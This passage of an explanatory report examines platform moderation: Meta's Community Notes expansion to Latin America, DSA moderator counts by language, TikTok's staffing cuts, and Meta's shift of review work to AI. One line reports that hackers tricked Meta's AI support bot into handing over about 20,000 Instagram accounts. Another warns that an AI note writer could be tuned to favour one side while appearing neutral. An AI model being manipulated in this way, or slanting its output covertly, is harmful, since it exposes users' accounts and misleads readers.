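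Several researchers have counted how many posts examined by professional fact-checkers carried a visible note. Indicator used posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. After the 2024 floods in Valencia, the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es looked at posts with claims that checkers had debunked, according to the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, EFCSN (2025). In a study that The Jakarta Post (2025) describes, Alexios Mantzarlis, then a researcher at Cornell, used a sample more favourable to Community Notes, made up of posts from US election day in 2024 for which volunteers had already proposed notes.

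| Posts examined | Platform | Share with a visible note | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checked by AFP's US bureau | Instagram | 3.0% | Indicator |
| Fact-checked by AFP's US bureau | X | 20.5% | Indicator |
| Debunked claims about the Valencia floods | X | 8.5% | EFCSN |
| Checkable posts with proposed notes, US election day | X | 29% | The Jakarta Post |

The 3.0% is the most relevant figure for Latin America because it is about Meta's own system. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. The figure covers only posts that AFP chose to check, so volunteers may have been adding notes to other false posts. Meta told Indicator that on a given day it labels twice as many US posts through notes as it did through the fact-checking programme, and that the new system needs time to develop. Mündges knows of no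 public data on the old US programme that would allow a comparison.

Most of the other evidence is from X, which publishes its data. The Board cites a study of notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, in which 8.3% reached "helpful" status and 87.7% still needed more ratings. A strict system will reject many notes, some of them rightly. But the Board also cites a study of misleading posts for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes, and X never showed the notes on 74% of those posts.

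Estimates of the delay before a note appears vary widely. The study of notes up to January 2025 gives an average of 26 hours, and another analysis gives 65.7 hours after the original post. In a comment to the Board, LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers, put the average at 14 days. The samples differ, and a few notes that appear months late can raise an average a lot. Even 26 hours is too long for a viral post, which usually gets most of its views in the first hours.

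Speed matters most in a crisis. During the 2024 riots in Southport, England, five prominent accounts that had spread false information published 1,060 posts on X at the height of the violence. One of those posts received a Community Note. Not all the posts were necessarily false, but the accounts drew more than 430 million views.

### What the Oversight Board advised

Meta asked the Board in November 2025 which conditions should keep a country out of the expansion. The Board received 23 public comments, three of them from Latin America and the Caribbean, and held two round tables with about 30 participants. It did not assess how well notes work in the United States. Meta had shared only summary figures, and those in confidence, so the Board relied mainly on research about X.

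The Board advised Meta to leave out four kinds of country at first: those with repressive governments and weak civil societies, those with a history of large disinformation networks, those in a crisis or long conflict, and those with persistent obstacles to internet access. Repressive countries could join once Meta had shown that contributors' anonymity withstands deliberate attacks. The Board also recommended that Meta wait where it cannot support the local languages and be cautious before elections.

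X's version of the formula also raises concern because it sorts people along a single scale. One expert told the Board that in a country with a liberal-conservative divide, volunteers might instead rate notes by whether the post supports a particular football star, and the software would treat that as the main division. Where several groups share a prejudice against a minority, a note attacking that minority could win approval across the divide and be published. Experts said the algorithm could handle several divisions at once, but Meta has not said that its version does.

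The Board asked Meta to report every six months on the criteria behind its choice of countries. In its formal response, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta said it was "implementing in part" and would update the Board on its progress. On 10 September, the day after the Latin American announcement, the Oversight Board (2026) said it had not received the first report and that the risk factors it had identified "certainly exist" in some of the 16 countries. It asked for data on the US programme before any expansion and urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

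The International Fact-Checking Network accuses Meta of ignoring the Oversight Board's advice, citing political detentions in Nicaragua, disinformation networks in El Salvador and Ecuador, and long instability in Venezuela. The accusation would be stronger if Meta had fully launched the program, because the Board recommended testing, and because notes that nobody sees cannot mislead the public. But even a test in Nicaragua creates records of who volunteered and how they rated political posts, and the Board could not confirm that Meta protects those records well enough.

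### The case for volunteer notes

Before the US test, Meta said it expected notes "to be less biased" than the fact-checking programme and to reach a greater scale, in a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The argument about scale has some merit, as the Board found in an earlier opinion that fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of posts in their queues. Some countries and languages also have few or no professional fact-checkers.

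Research also supports some of the claims about quality. Researchers who examined a sample of X notes on Covid-19 vaccines reported in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 2024 that the notes were accurate and cited sources of moderate or high credibility. They did not study whether the notes changed readers' minds. Other studies cited by the Board found that the combined judgements of ordinary people can come close to those of professionals, that readers trust notes more than fact-checkers' warnings, and that engagement with a post can fall once it has a note. The Board also cites contrary results, including research in which crowds were less accurate than professionals.

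The claim of less bias is harder to judge. On X, US contributors tend to write notes on posts from the other political side and to rate notes from their own side as helpful. The formula keeps much of this bias out of the published notes, but partly by publishing little on divisive subjects. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, told the Board that roughly half of the notes in its research covered "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes on political events often stayed hidden. Readers may see the system as fairer simply because its published notes seldom contradict them on politics.

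Organised groups can also exploit the need for agreement. Researchers who studied X's system found that 5% to 20% of raters, acting strategically, could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Meta told the Board that it monitors contributors' behaviour and had found no coordinated abuse so far.

### Unpaid volunteers, fact-checkers and AI

Renée DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis told the Board that writing and rating notes is unpaid "data labor" that benefits the platforms, and that journalists, experts and marginalised communities may do a disproportionate share of it. Most notes never reach readers. According to one study of X, a minority of contributors write most of the notes, and those whose notes repeatedly go unpublished are more likely to stop contributing. Meta would have to keep recruiting in each of the 16 countries to replace them.

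Fact-checkers also do some of the work behind volunteer notes. One study of X found that fact-checking organisations were the third most common source cited in notes worldwide. When a volunteer in Colombia links to a Colombian fact-check, the outlet has paid for the reporting, and Meta gets the correction free. LatamChequea (2026), which has 47 member organisations, wants Meta to run paid fact-checking and volunteer notes together because it argues that volunteers will have fewer reliable articles to cite if Meta stops paying fact-checkers. The size of the drop depends on whether other funders step in, and the partners that rely most on Meta would be the first to cut back.

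AI can write some notes in place of volunteers. X allows AI programs to submit notes, and eight of them wrote 50.3% of all notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's count, which Mündges cites. Meta told the Board that it does not plan to allow this. Its contributors may use AI to help draft notes, but a person must submit each note and counts as its author. In an early look at a small, unrepresentative set of Meta's US notes, Indicator found some that were inaccurate and possibly AI-generated.

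The Board warned that AI programs trained on similar data could produce similar notes and crowd out minority views, and that someone could adjust a program to favour one side while it appeared neutral. AI-written drafts also add to the raters' work, because each one needs people on both sides of an argument to read it and vote. On X, most notes were already waiting for more ratings before AI programs began submitting drafts.

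## Platform moderators in the European Union, counted by language

Only the platform can take a post down, and moderators make that decision when software does not. Until 2023, outsiders learned how many moderators a platform had mostly from leaked documents. The EU's Digital Services Act now makes the largest platforms publish the number twice a year, with a separate count for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

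### What the law asks for

Article 42 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It requires them to report how many staff they assign to moderating their EU service in each language, and to describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023).

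At first each company chose its own format and way of counting. *Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024), a Danish government study of eight social networks by the Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, found that YouTube counted anyone who had viewed at least ten videos in six months, while other companies listed the people who could speak a language. Some counted a person once for each language they spoke.

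A common template for Digital Services Act reports took effect on 1 July 2025. Platforms now fill in the same machine-readable tables for the same six-month periods and list their own staff separately from outside contractors. Companies published the first of these reports in February 2026, covering July to December 2025, and the second in August, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

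In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first round of reports from eight large social networks and found errors or gaps in all eight. X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. TikTok used country codes instead of language codes for seven languages, such as "ie" (Ireland) instead of "ga" (Irish). Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English. YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without saying what they do, though a year earlier it had explained that such moderators review images and other items that need no language. The companies still don't agree on who counts as a moderator for a language.

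The reports also leave out much of the information needed to judge a moderation team. They don't give hours, so a person who looks at a few Danish posts a month counts the same as one who does nothing else. They don't show where moderators work or what they earn, so a company could move a job from Berlin to a cheaper city and report the same number. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of moderation under the Act, observes that platforms also don't have to report the language of the posts they act on. Without that information, outsiders can't calculate how many Danish posts a Danish-speaking moderator handles.

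It is just as hard to find out how much AI-made material moderators handle. If a TikTok moderator takes down the fake video of the politician confessing to bribes, TikTok must send a record of the decision to a public EU database. The record has a field for the type of content, with synthetic media as one option. Trujillo and colleagues found that in the second half of 2025 TikTok never chose that option, while X chose it for almost all of its roughly 218,000 records. Neither figure can be an accurate count of the AI-made material removed.

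### The counts

*Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, by INACH, a European network against online hate, gives the number of moderators by language that Meta, TikTok and YouTube reported for the second half of 2024. The table combines these counts with X's own figures, which cover April to September of either 2024 or 2025, and the figures for Snapchat and LinkedIn from the 2024 Danish study. X's column counts moderators only by their main language, so it shows zero for Latvian, which one moderator knew as a second language. Every other zero means that the company listed nobody for that language.

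| Language | Meta | TikTok | YouTube | X | Snapchat | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latvian | 4 | 22 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estonian | 6 | 17 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slovenian | 8 | 37 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 19 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Danish | 39 | 15 | 19 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| German | 470 | 532 | 250 | 69 | 73 | 23 |
| Portuguese | 2,088 | 160 | 264 | 5 | 18 | 34 |
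| Spanish | 3,110 | 531 | 543 | 15 | 72 | 40 |
| English | 212 | 1,524 | 4,187 | 1,117 | 1,148 | 1,152 |

Meta's newer figures for the smallest languages are lower still. In the second half of 2025 it had one moderator for Maltese, two for Latvian and three for Estonian, all covering both Facebook and Instagram. The figures come from the Danish centre's follow-up study, *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (roughly, "A rosy picture of transparency?", 2026). Keeping one seat filled day and night takes just over four people working 40 hours a week, so Meta can't have a Latvian or Estonian speaker on duty at all hours. If the fake confession appears in Estonian on the night before an election, it may have to wait for an Estonian-speaking moderator's shift to start, unless software catches it first.

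Of the eight networks in the 2024 study, only Facebook and Instagram had moderators for all 24 languages. By the second half of 2025, no network did. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators. Snapchat had 21 per million users in Denmark, TikTok had seven, Facebook and Instagram had six, and YouTube had three. YouTube's ratio is probably too low because the company counts accounts rather than people. It reported 8 million users in Denmark, which has about 6 million inhabitants, and 47 million in the Netherlands, which has 18 million.

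Large changes from one report to the next often come from new ways of counting. Meta had 147 Spanish-speaking moderators in the 2024 Danish study and 3,110 in its report for the second half of that year. It almost certainly hadn't hired 3,000 people. For Spanish and some other languages, the report also counts moderators who work on posts from outside the EU. Meta also revised one of its old figures for Danish from 6 to 25. YouTube's count for English fell from 17,507 to 4,187 after it put 5,747 people in its language-agnostic category. Together, the two newer figures are 57% of the old one, but the reports don't show how much of the difference was a real cut.

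X's decline looks more certain, because both of its figures cover a worldwide team. In November 2023 it had 2,294 moderators, all of whom knew English and one of whom was a native Dutch speaker, according to Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). In the later report, X gave the total as 1,275, a drop of 44%, and about a third of the team had been in the job for less than a year. Counting second-language speakers, X had moderators for 12 of the 24 official languages, but only one person each for Croatian, Greek, Irish, Latvian and Polish. An earlier cut of almost 20%, which also reduced the number of languages covered, had led the Commission to send X a formal request for information, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation*.

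A larger team doesn't necessarily act on more complaints. In the second half of 2025, Facebook took 9 moderation actions for every 100 items that people reported as illegal, Instagram took 19 and X took 64, according to the 2026 Danish study. These rates aren't directly comparable, since people may report different kinds of posts on each network, and Facebook may receive more reports about legal posts. But they show that staffing figures alone aren't enough to rank the platforms by how well they protect users.

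### TikTok's smaller team

TikTok reported 3,738 EU moderators for the first half of 2026, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today. Its audience grew over the same period.

| Period | Moderators | EU users | Moderators per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2023 | 6,287 | 135.9 million | 46 |
| January to June 2024 | 6,354 | Probably 136 to 169 million | 38 to 47 |
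| July to December 2025 | 3,674 | 178 million | 21 |
| January to June 2026 | 3,738 | 189 million | 20 |

The user figures for 2023 and 2025 are from Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The range for 2024 runs from the 2023 figure to the 169 million that TikTok reported for the first half of 2025. Across that range, there were about twice as many users per moderator in 2026 as in 2024. TikTok added 64 moderators in the first half of 2026, but its audience grew faster, so the number of moderators per user still fell slightly.

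The number of moderators with specific language skills began to fall while the total was still rising. TikTok's total grew by 67 in the first half of 2024, but Kroet (2024) reports in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that the company had fewer moderators for English, French and German and more who weren't assigned to any language. It had none for Maltese or Irish.

| Language | TikTok moderators, late 2023 | TikTok moderators, second half of 2024 |
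|---|---|---|
| English | 2,334 | 1,524 |
| German | 837 | 532 |
| French | 650 | 509 |
| Spanish | 515 | 531 |
| Danish | 27 | 15 |
| Latvian | 10 | 22 |
| Lithuanian | 9 | 19 |
| Estonian | 7 | 17 |
| All EU languages added together | 5,950 | 4,357 |

The largest cuts were in English and German, while moderator numbers for the three Baltic languages roughly doubled from a very low base. Danish lost more than half its moderators and had only 11 by the second half of 2025. The Danish centre calls this worrying because it estimates that under-18s account for 43% of the time people in Denmark spend on TikTok.

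The counts can't show which offices lost jobs. TikTok has put hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain at risk as it moves to an AI-led approach, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*. Some of those workers may have handled posts from the EU, so the British cuts could account for part of the fall in the EU figures or for none of it. A German-speaking moderator could have worked in Germany, Ireland or Spain. If TikTok moved that job to a contractor in another country, the count would stay the same as long as the contractor also handled EU posts.

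Software now makes most moderation decisions. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed around 104 million items in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok defends this approach as accurate, saying that people confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions from the second half of 2025 as correct. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), which covers the previous half-year, also cites faster work, saying that the company cut its median response time to orders from government authorities from six hours to three.

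The 97.6% is the precision, or the share of removals that were right. Software made about 105 million of TikTok's 112 million removals in that half-year. If 2.4% of those were wrong, the software wrongly removed about 2.5 million items.

Precision also doesn't account for the harmful posts that the software missed. Recall does, because it is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the system catches. TikTok reported a recall of 93.8% for the second half of 2025, and also reported that software made 93.8% of its removals. The match may be a coincidence, but more likely TikTok divided the posts its software removed by all the posts it removed. A harmful video that neither software nor a moderator found would then not count as a miss. TikTok's reported accuracy also dropped from 99.2% to 91.8% between the two halves of 2025, more likely because the template changed the calculation than because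 the software got worse. TikTok broke these measures down by country, although the template requires them by language, so it is hard to check whether its software makes more mistakes in Estonian than in English.

People were involved in the other 5.9% of removals in the first half of 2026, or about 6.1 million. Divided among 3,738 moderators, that is about 1,640 removals each in six months, or 13 per working day. This figure understates their workload because, as the first section described, moderators often face hundreds or thousands of cases a shift and leave many of those posts online. They also handle complaints from users, of which the eight networks in the Danish study receive up to 2.5 million a month, and their decisions help to train the software. The content they remove can range from a two-word comment to an hour of live video. Since software takes the clearer cases, the posts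 that reach people are probably the harder ones.

The figure can't show a trend either. The same calculation for the second half of 2025 gives about 1,890 removals per moderator, but the drop to 1,640 doesn't mean the job got easier. Comparisons with earlier years are even less useful, because TikTok's total jumped from 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025 to 112 million in the second, when it first included comments, according to Global Dating Insights.

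### Moderators compared with the number of posts

A hundred moderators may be plenty for Slovenian but far too few for Spanish, because people post much more in Spanish. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues, is the first study to compare moderator counts with how much people post in each language. The researchers averaged the counts from reports published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, and treated any EU language missing from a report as having no moderators.

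No platform publishes the number of posts by language, so the team had to estimate it. For X they used 375 million tweets from a single day, and for YouTube a random sample of about 26,000 videos. Software identified the language of each item, and the team adjusted its results to match the judgements of native speakers. They then divided the number of moderators for each language by the amount of content and compared the result with English:

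allocation = (moderators in the language ÷ content in the language) ÷ (English moderators ÷ English content)

An allocation of 100% means that a language has as many moderators per post as English. On X, Portuguese had 9%, and Spanish and Arabic had 7% each. X had 27 moderators for every million English posts a day, and about two for every million Spanish posts. Only Bulgarian and German had more moderators per post than English. Bulgarian ranked high because people post so little in it. Italian had a similar number of moderators for 78 times as many posts.

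The study also found that 16 million of X's EU users (14%) were in countries where X had no moderators for the national language. LinkedIn had the same gap for 8 million of its EU users (16%), and Snapchat for 7 million (7%). YouTube, Meta and TikTok had at least some moderators for nearly all the official languages.

The 16 million users live in countries whose language X doesn't cover, but many of them post in English or another language. On average, the uncovered national languages made up only 31% of tweets in those countries. The number is also out of date. The percentage implies that X had about 114 million EU users at the time, but it reported only 65 million for the second half of 2025, possibly because it had changed how it counts them. In its later report, X still had no moderators for half of the official languages, so the gap remains even if it affects fewer people.

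YouTube, by contrast, had more moderators for its content in most EU languages than in English, with Spanish and Portuguese as the main exceptions. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 55% of English's allocation on YouTube, compared with 7.5% on X. The team takes the Spanish and Portuguese results as a sign that YouTube underinvests in Latin America.

Some of YouTube's good result may come from its counting rule. If reviewing ten Danish videos in six months is enough to count as a Danish moderator, someone who mostly reviews English videos can also be counted under Danish. That would raise the smaller languages' numbers more than English's. The gap between YouTube and X is so wide that the rule probably doesn't explain all of it, but the 55% may be too high.

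The researchers acknowledge that an equal allocation wouldn't necessarily be fair. One language may have more harmful posts than another, and 27 moderators per million English posts may be too few. They suggest several reasons for the differences. Advertising brings in more money in rich countries, which gives platforms a reason to protect users there, but wages are higher there too. Some platforms seem to want at least one moderator per language, and some governments put more pressure on platforms than others do.

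### How much hate speech the reported staff could stop

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tried to find out how much moderation a team of a given size could do. They had native speakers of eight languages label 540,000 tweets from 21 September 2022, a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter. About 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had removed the violent ones no more often than the others.

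The team then simulated a system in which software scores each tweet for likely hate and early popularity, and moderators read the highest-scoring tweets first. The software often confused swearing with hate, so it was too unreliable to remove tweets by itself. But it was good at sorting tweets, since about half of all hateful tweets were in the 3.2% that it rated most suspicious. On these averages, a moderator who read all of that 3.2% would find one hateful tweet in about 22. This is another reason why the number of removals is a poor measure of how much work moderators do.

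With the moderator numbers X had reported, the simulated system prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. It meaningfully reduced such engagement in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained in effect unmoderated. A high level of protection required around 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic, partly because the software was worse at recognising hate in Arabic. Languages with weak AI tools therefore need more people for the same result, but on X they tended to have fewer.

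Cost only partly justifies employing too few moderators. If moderators were paid $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices, preventing 80% of engagement with hateful English tweets would cost about 1.3% of the platform's annual revenue. Doing the same for German would cost about $21 million a year. Covering all eight languages would cost 7.9% of revenue, which is a lot for any company. These estimates cover only one kind of harmful post on a text-based platform. They also assume slower reviewing than platforms probably use, so the true cost may be lower. The study didn't estimate the cost of reviewing videos, which TikTok would have to pay for.

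### What the numbers show outside the EU

The Act applies only to services offered in the EU, but some figures reported under it cover a wider area. X's 1,275 moderators are its worldwide total, and X states that they handle reports from across the world. The 15 whose main working language is Spanish, and up to 41 more who know it as a second language, therefore also have to cover Mexico, Colombia and Argentina. The EU rule has revealed how few Spanish-speaking moderators X has for Latin America, where no comparable rule has forced X to disclose this.

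Meta's numbers are harder to use in this way. Its 2,961 Spanish and 1,923 Portuguese speakers in the second half of 2025 include people who review posts from outside the EU, and Meta doesn't say how many work mainly on Latin America. Meta also doesn't publish how much people post in each language, so even a large team may be too small for its workload. A single count for Spanish also can't show whether a moderator in Madrid would understand an insult common in Lima. This problem is worse for Arabic, whose spoken varieties differ much more.

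There are no figures for most of the world's languages. Most platforms report moderator numbers only for the EU's official languages, which leaves out Hindi, Swahili and Tagalog. Tonneau and colleagues excluded Indonesian and Turkish from their staffing comparison because X had reported no moderators for either, which could mean that X had none or that it had not disclosed them. Meta publishes some information about its moderation staff in a separate report on Turkey.

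The EU figures can't be used to estimate the missing figures for other languages. Meta had 2 moderators for Latvian, which has fewer than two million native speakers, but it was legally required to publish that number, and regulators could question it. Platforms have no such duty for languages with fifty times as many speakers in countries with weaker regulators, so coverage there could be better or much worse than in Latvia. Leaked and court evidence on those languages has to come from the workers and the people whose posts they judge.

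## Meta's plan to move content review to AI

Meta is giving much of its moderators' work to AI, so its moderator counts in the EU reports may soon be less informative. On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to find and remove posts that break its rules, and would rely less on outside suppliers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of those suppliers.

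The new systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Meta's older filters sometimes struggled with satire and changes in everyday language, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. In 2025 Meta already used language models to take posts out of the reviewers' queue when a model classified them with high confidence as breaking no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta now also uses the models to decide what to remove.

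Meta published early results for a few kinds of rule-breaking. The AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta chose which results to publish and did not break them down by language.

### Which decisions stay with people

The March announcement and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) together describe how the company will divide the work.

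| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Repetitive reviews of graphic content | Increasingly AI |
| Finding scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing tactics | Increasingly AI |
| Writing the rules, and training and testing the AI | Staff |
| Final decision on an appeal against a disabled account | Staff |
| Reports to law enforcement | Staff |
| Decision on an appeal against the removal of a single post | Meta doesn't say |

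Before a model makes real decisions, Meta compares the model's judgements with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. It switches to the model only if the model consistently does better than current methods. Staff then track the model's accuracy and adjust the model when problems appear. Meta also requires each model to meet accuracy benchmarks, but doesn't say what they are.

The missing detail about appeals matters to ordinary users. Suppose Meta's AI removes the fake video of the politician's confession, posted from an account that impersonates him, and then removes a newspaper's clip showing readers how to recognise the fake. The newspaper can appeal, but Meta promises a human decision only if Meta has disabled the newspaper's account. If a similar model reviews the appeal, it may well repeat the mistake.

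### What the 90% refers to

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, and that the company wanted to raise the share above 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. Other outlets then changed the meaning of the 90% figure. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies it to staff in the headline but to tasks in the article. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) gives the narrower version in its text, 90% of the review workload "for specific content formats".

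The 90% is a share of the reviews that people would otherwise do, and only for some kinds of content. It excludes posts that Meta's older software removes without human review, and it isn't a share of jobs. If the current half applies to one of these kinds, then of every 100 such posts that used to go to reviewers, about 50 still do, and 10 or fewer would under the plan. That would cut the remaining human reviews by at least 80%. Reviewers' hours would probably fall by less, because the AI would take the easy cases and leave the slow ones.

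It is also unclear when AI began doing half of Meta's reviews. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates this to 2025, while Hutchinson gives half as the share in June 2026. If The Decoder is right, AI was already doing half of the reviews in March, when Meta described its new systems as an experiment. One possible explanation is that the half includes the harmless posts that models cleared from the queue in 2025. Clearing those posts is easier than deciding what to remove.

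People familiar with the plan told the Financial Times that Meta mainly wants to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies this and says it wants to improve quality.

### Cuts inside Meta

In August, Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) that executives had considered cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its employees on 20 May, but called off planning for a second round in November. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, the company told Reuters that it never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce and that the exercise left out several major units, which it didn't name.

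The Reuters investigation is weak evidence about moderators because it concerned Meta's own employees, while many moderators work for contractors and don't appear in Meta's headcount. But the 8,000 people who lost their jobs in May included members of the "integrity teams", which do related work on disinformation, hate speech and harassment, according to *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a critique by APC, an international network of digital rights groups.

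In June, hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. This supports employees' complaints that Meta was introducing AI too quickly, but it doesn't show that AI judges posts badly, because it was a failure of account security.

On 25 November, the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who described moderation by "skeleton teams". Summaries of the article differ on the size of the cuts. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), some teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that some teams still had half or two thirds of their staff.

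The employees said the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts it shouldn't. They also said users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Some of the errors they see may therefore remain because too few people are left to fix them, even if the AI makes no more mistakes than reviewers did.

The same article cites Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The rise is hard to interpret because the count also goes up when more people report to the group or when Meta enforces a rule more strictly.

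### How Meta and its employees could both be right

Meta replied that in its latest tests, the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations. It also said users can appeal. An average like this can hide a large problem in smaller languages. In the invented example below, reviewers get 10 of every 100 decisions wrong in every language.

| Languages | Share of decisions | Reviewers' mistakes per 100 | AI's mistakes per 100 |
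|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 95% | 10 | 8 |
| Small | 5% | 10 | 22 |
| All | 100% | 10 | 8.7 |

In this example, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but more than twice as many in the small languages. Meta's public statements about its test don't include the languages, number of posts or types of content, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the real results are similar.

Meta may also define a mistake as a disagreement with its most experienced reviewers, since it uses their decisions for comparison. That makes sense in English, but Meta had only two moderators for Latvian in late 2025. Fewer reviewers would mean fewer human decisions for training new models. Meta trained its current models partly on past human rulings on appeals.

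It's also unclear which model the 13% describes. Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A good result for one model is only weak evidence about the other.

Meta's regular reports don't fill these gaps. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 gives precision as about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means roughly one action in 11 on Facebook was wrong. These are worldwide averages for all of Meta's enforcement, whether AI or a person made the decision.

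The report also credits language models with reducing adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. But in March, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had said that the company would also start using AI to measure rule-breaking, beginning with its next reports, so part of the drop could come from the new way of measuring. Such changes can affect Meta's figures, as when nudity on Instagram appeared to rise in late 2025 after the company changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. If similar models both remove posts and measure what remains, they may also miss the same posts both times.

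A better test would start with a random sample of posts in each language, including posts Meta had left online. Native speakers from outside the company would judge them without knowing what the AI or the reviewers had decided. Meta could then publish, for each language, how many removals were right and how many rule-breaking posts the AI and the reviewers each caught. The sample would have to be large because rule-breaking posts are rare, but Tonneau and colleagues had native speakers label hundreds of thousands of tweets in eight languages. Outsiders can't run this test because they can't see the posts Meta has removed. An easier first step would be for Meta to publish the share of successful appeals by language.

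### Contractors in Barcelona and Dublin

The largest known cut came before the March announcement. The Canadian outsourcing firm Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended its contract, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). They had reviewed posts in Spanish, Catalan, French, Dutch, Hebrew and Portuguese, and their pay depended on the language they worked in. A small union, FIST, asked a court in September 2026 to cancel the layoffs. It calls them retaliation and says more than half of the workers had already taken legal action over the pay differences. Lawyers for Meta and Telus told the court that the layoffs were for economic reasons.

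AI probably didn't take over all of that work. Meta's count of Spanish-speaking moderators fell by only about 5% between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, even though the layoffs happened between those periods. The count includes people outside Spain, and Meta may have changed its method, but the small drop suggests that other moderators took over much of the work. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) also reports that both companies are moving part of their moderation to cheaper countries.

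The link to AI is clearer in Dublin. Covalen, owned by the Irish firm CPL, does moderation and AI training for Meta and employs about 2,000 people in the city, according to the Irish Examiner's *Laid off workers at Meta contractor Covalen to mount strike action*. In November 2025 it announced 420 job cuts, and it later moved about 100 of the affected workers to other jobs, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026). In April 2026 it told staff that about 720 more jobs were at risk. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, links this second round to Meta's plan to use fewer outside suppliers.

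Covalen workers went on strike on 6, 15 and 16 January 2026 and held further strikes in May. They wanted the company to recognise their union and pay more than the legal minimum for redundancy. That minimum is two weeks' pay for each year of service plus one extra week, with weekly pay capped at €600, according to the Communications Workers' Union's *Workers at outsourcing firm Covalen to take strike action* (2026). Someone with four years at Covalen would get at most €5,400. RTÉ reported that union organiser Fionnuala Ní Bhrógáin said at a protest outside Meta's Dublin headquarters that outsourced workers could not go on being "the shock absorbers for the AI transition".

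These workers can't easily move to a rival. TikTok announced in July that it would cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there. Meta itself told about 350 of its 1,800 Irish employees in May that they might lose their jobs.

There is little sign that AI training is replacing the lost moderation jobs. Covalen did both kinds of work, and its redundancy figures combine them. Meta needed more people for AI training, but it found some of them among its own engineers. It moved 20% to 30% of the engineers in its infrastructure and product teams to data labelling, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, and later let some return to their old teams.

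### The case for automation

The best argument for Meta's plan is that moderation harms many of the people who do it. Some of the Barcelona workers took legal action over the psychological effects of constantly viewing violent content. If AI handles the repetitive reviews, fewer people will have to watch killings and abuse for a living. Staff will still have to view some of this material to train and test the models, but one labelled video can help a model classify many others.

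AI can also work at all hours, which would help in a language such as Estonian, where Meta has too few moderators to cover every shift. Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The two figures can't be compared directly, because one counts people and the other counts languages. Those 80 languages probably already covered most internet users, so the new systems may add many languages but only a small share of people.

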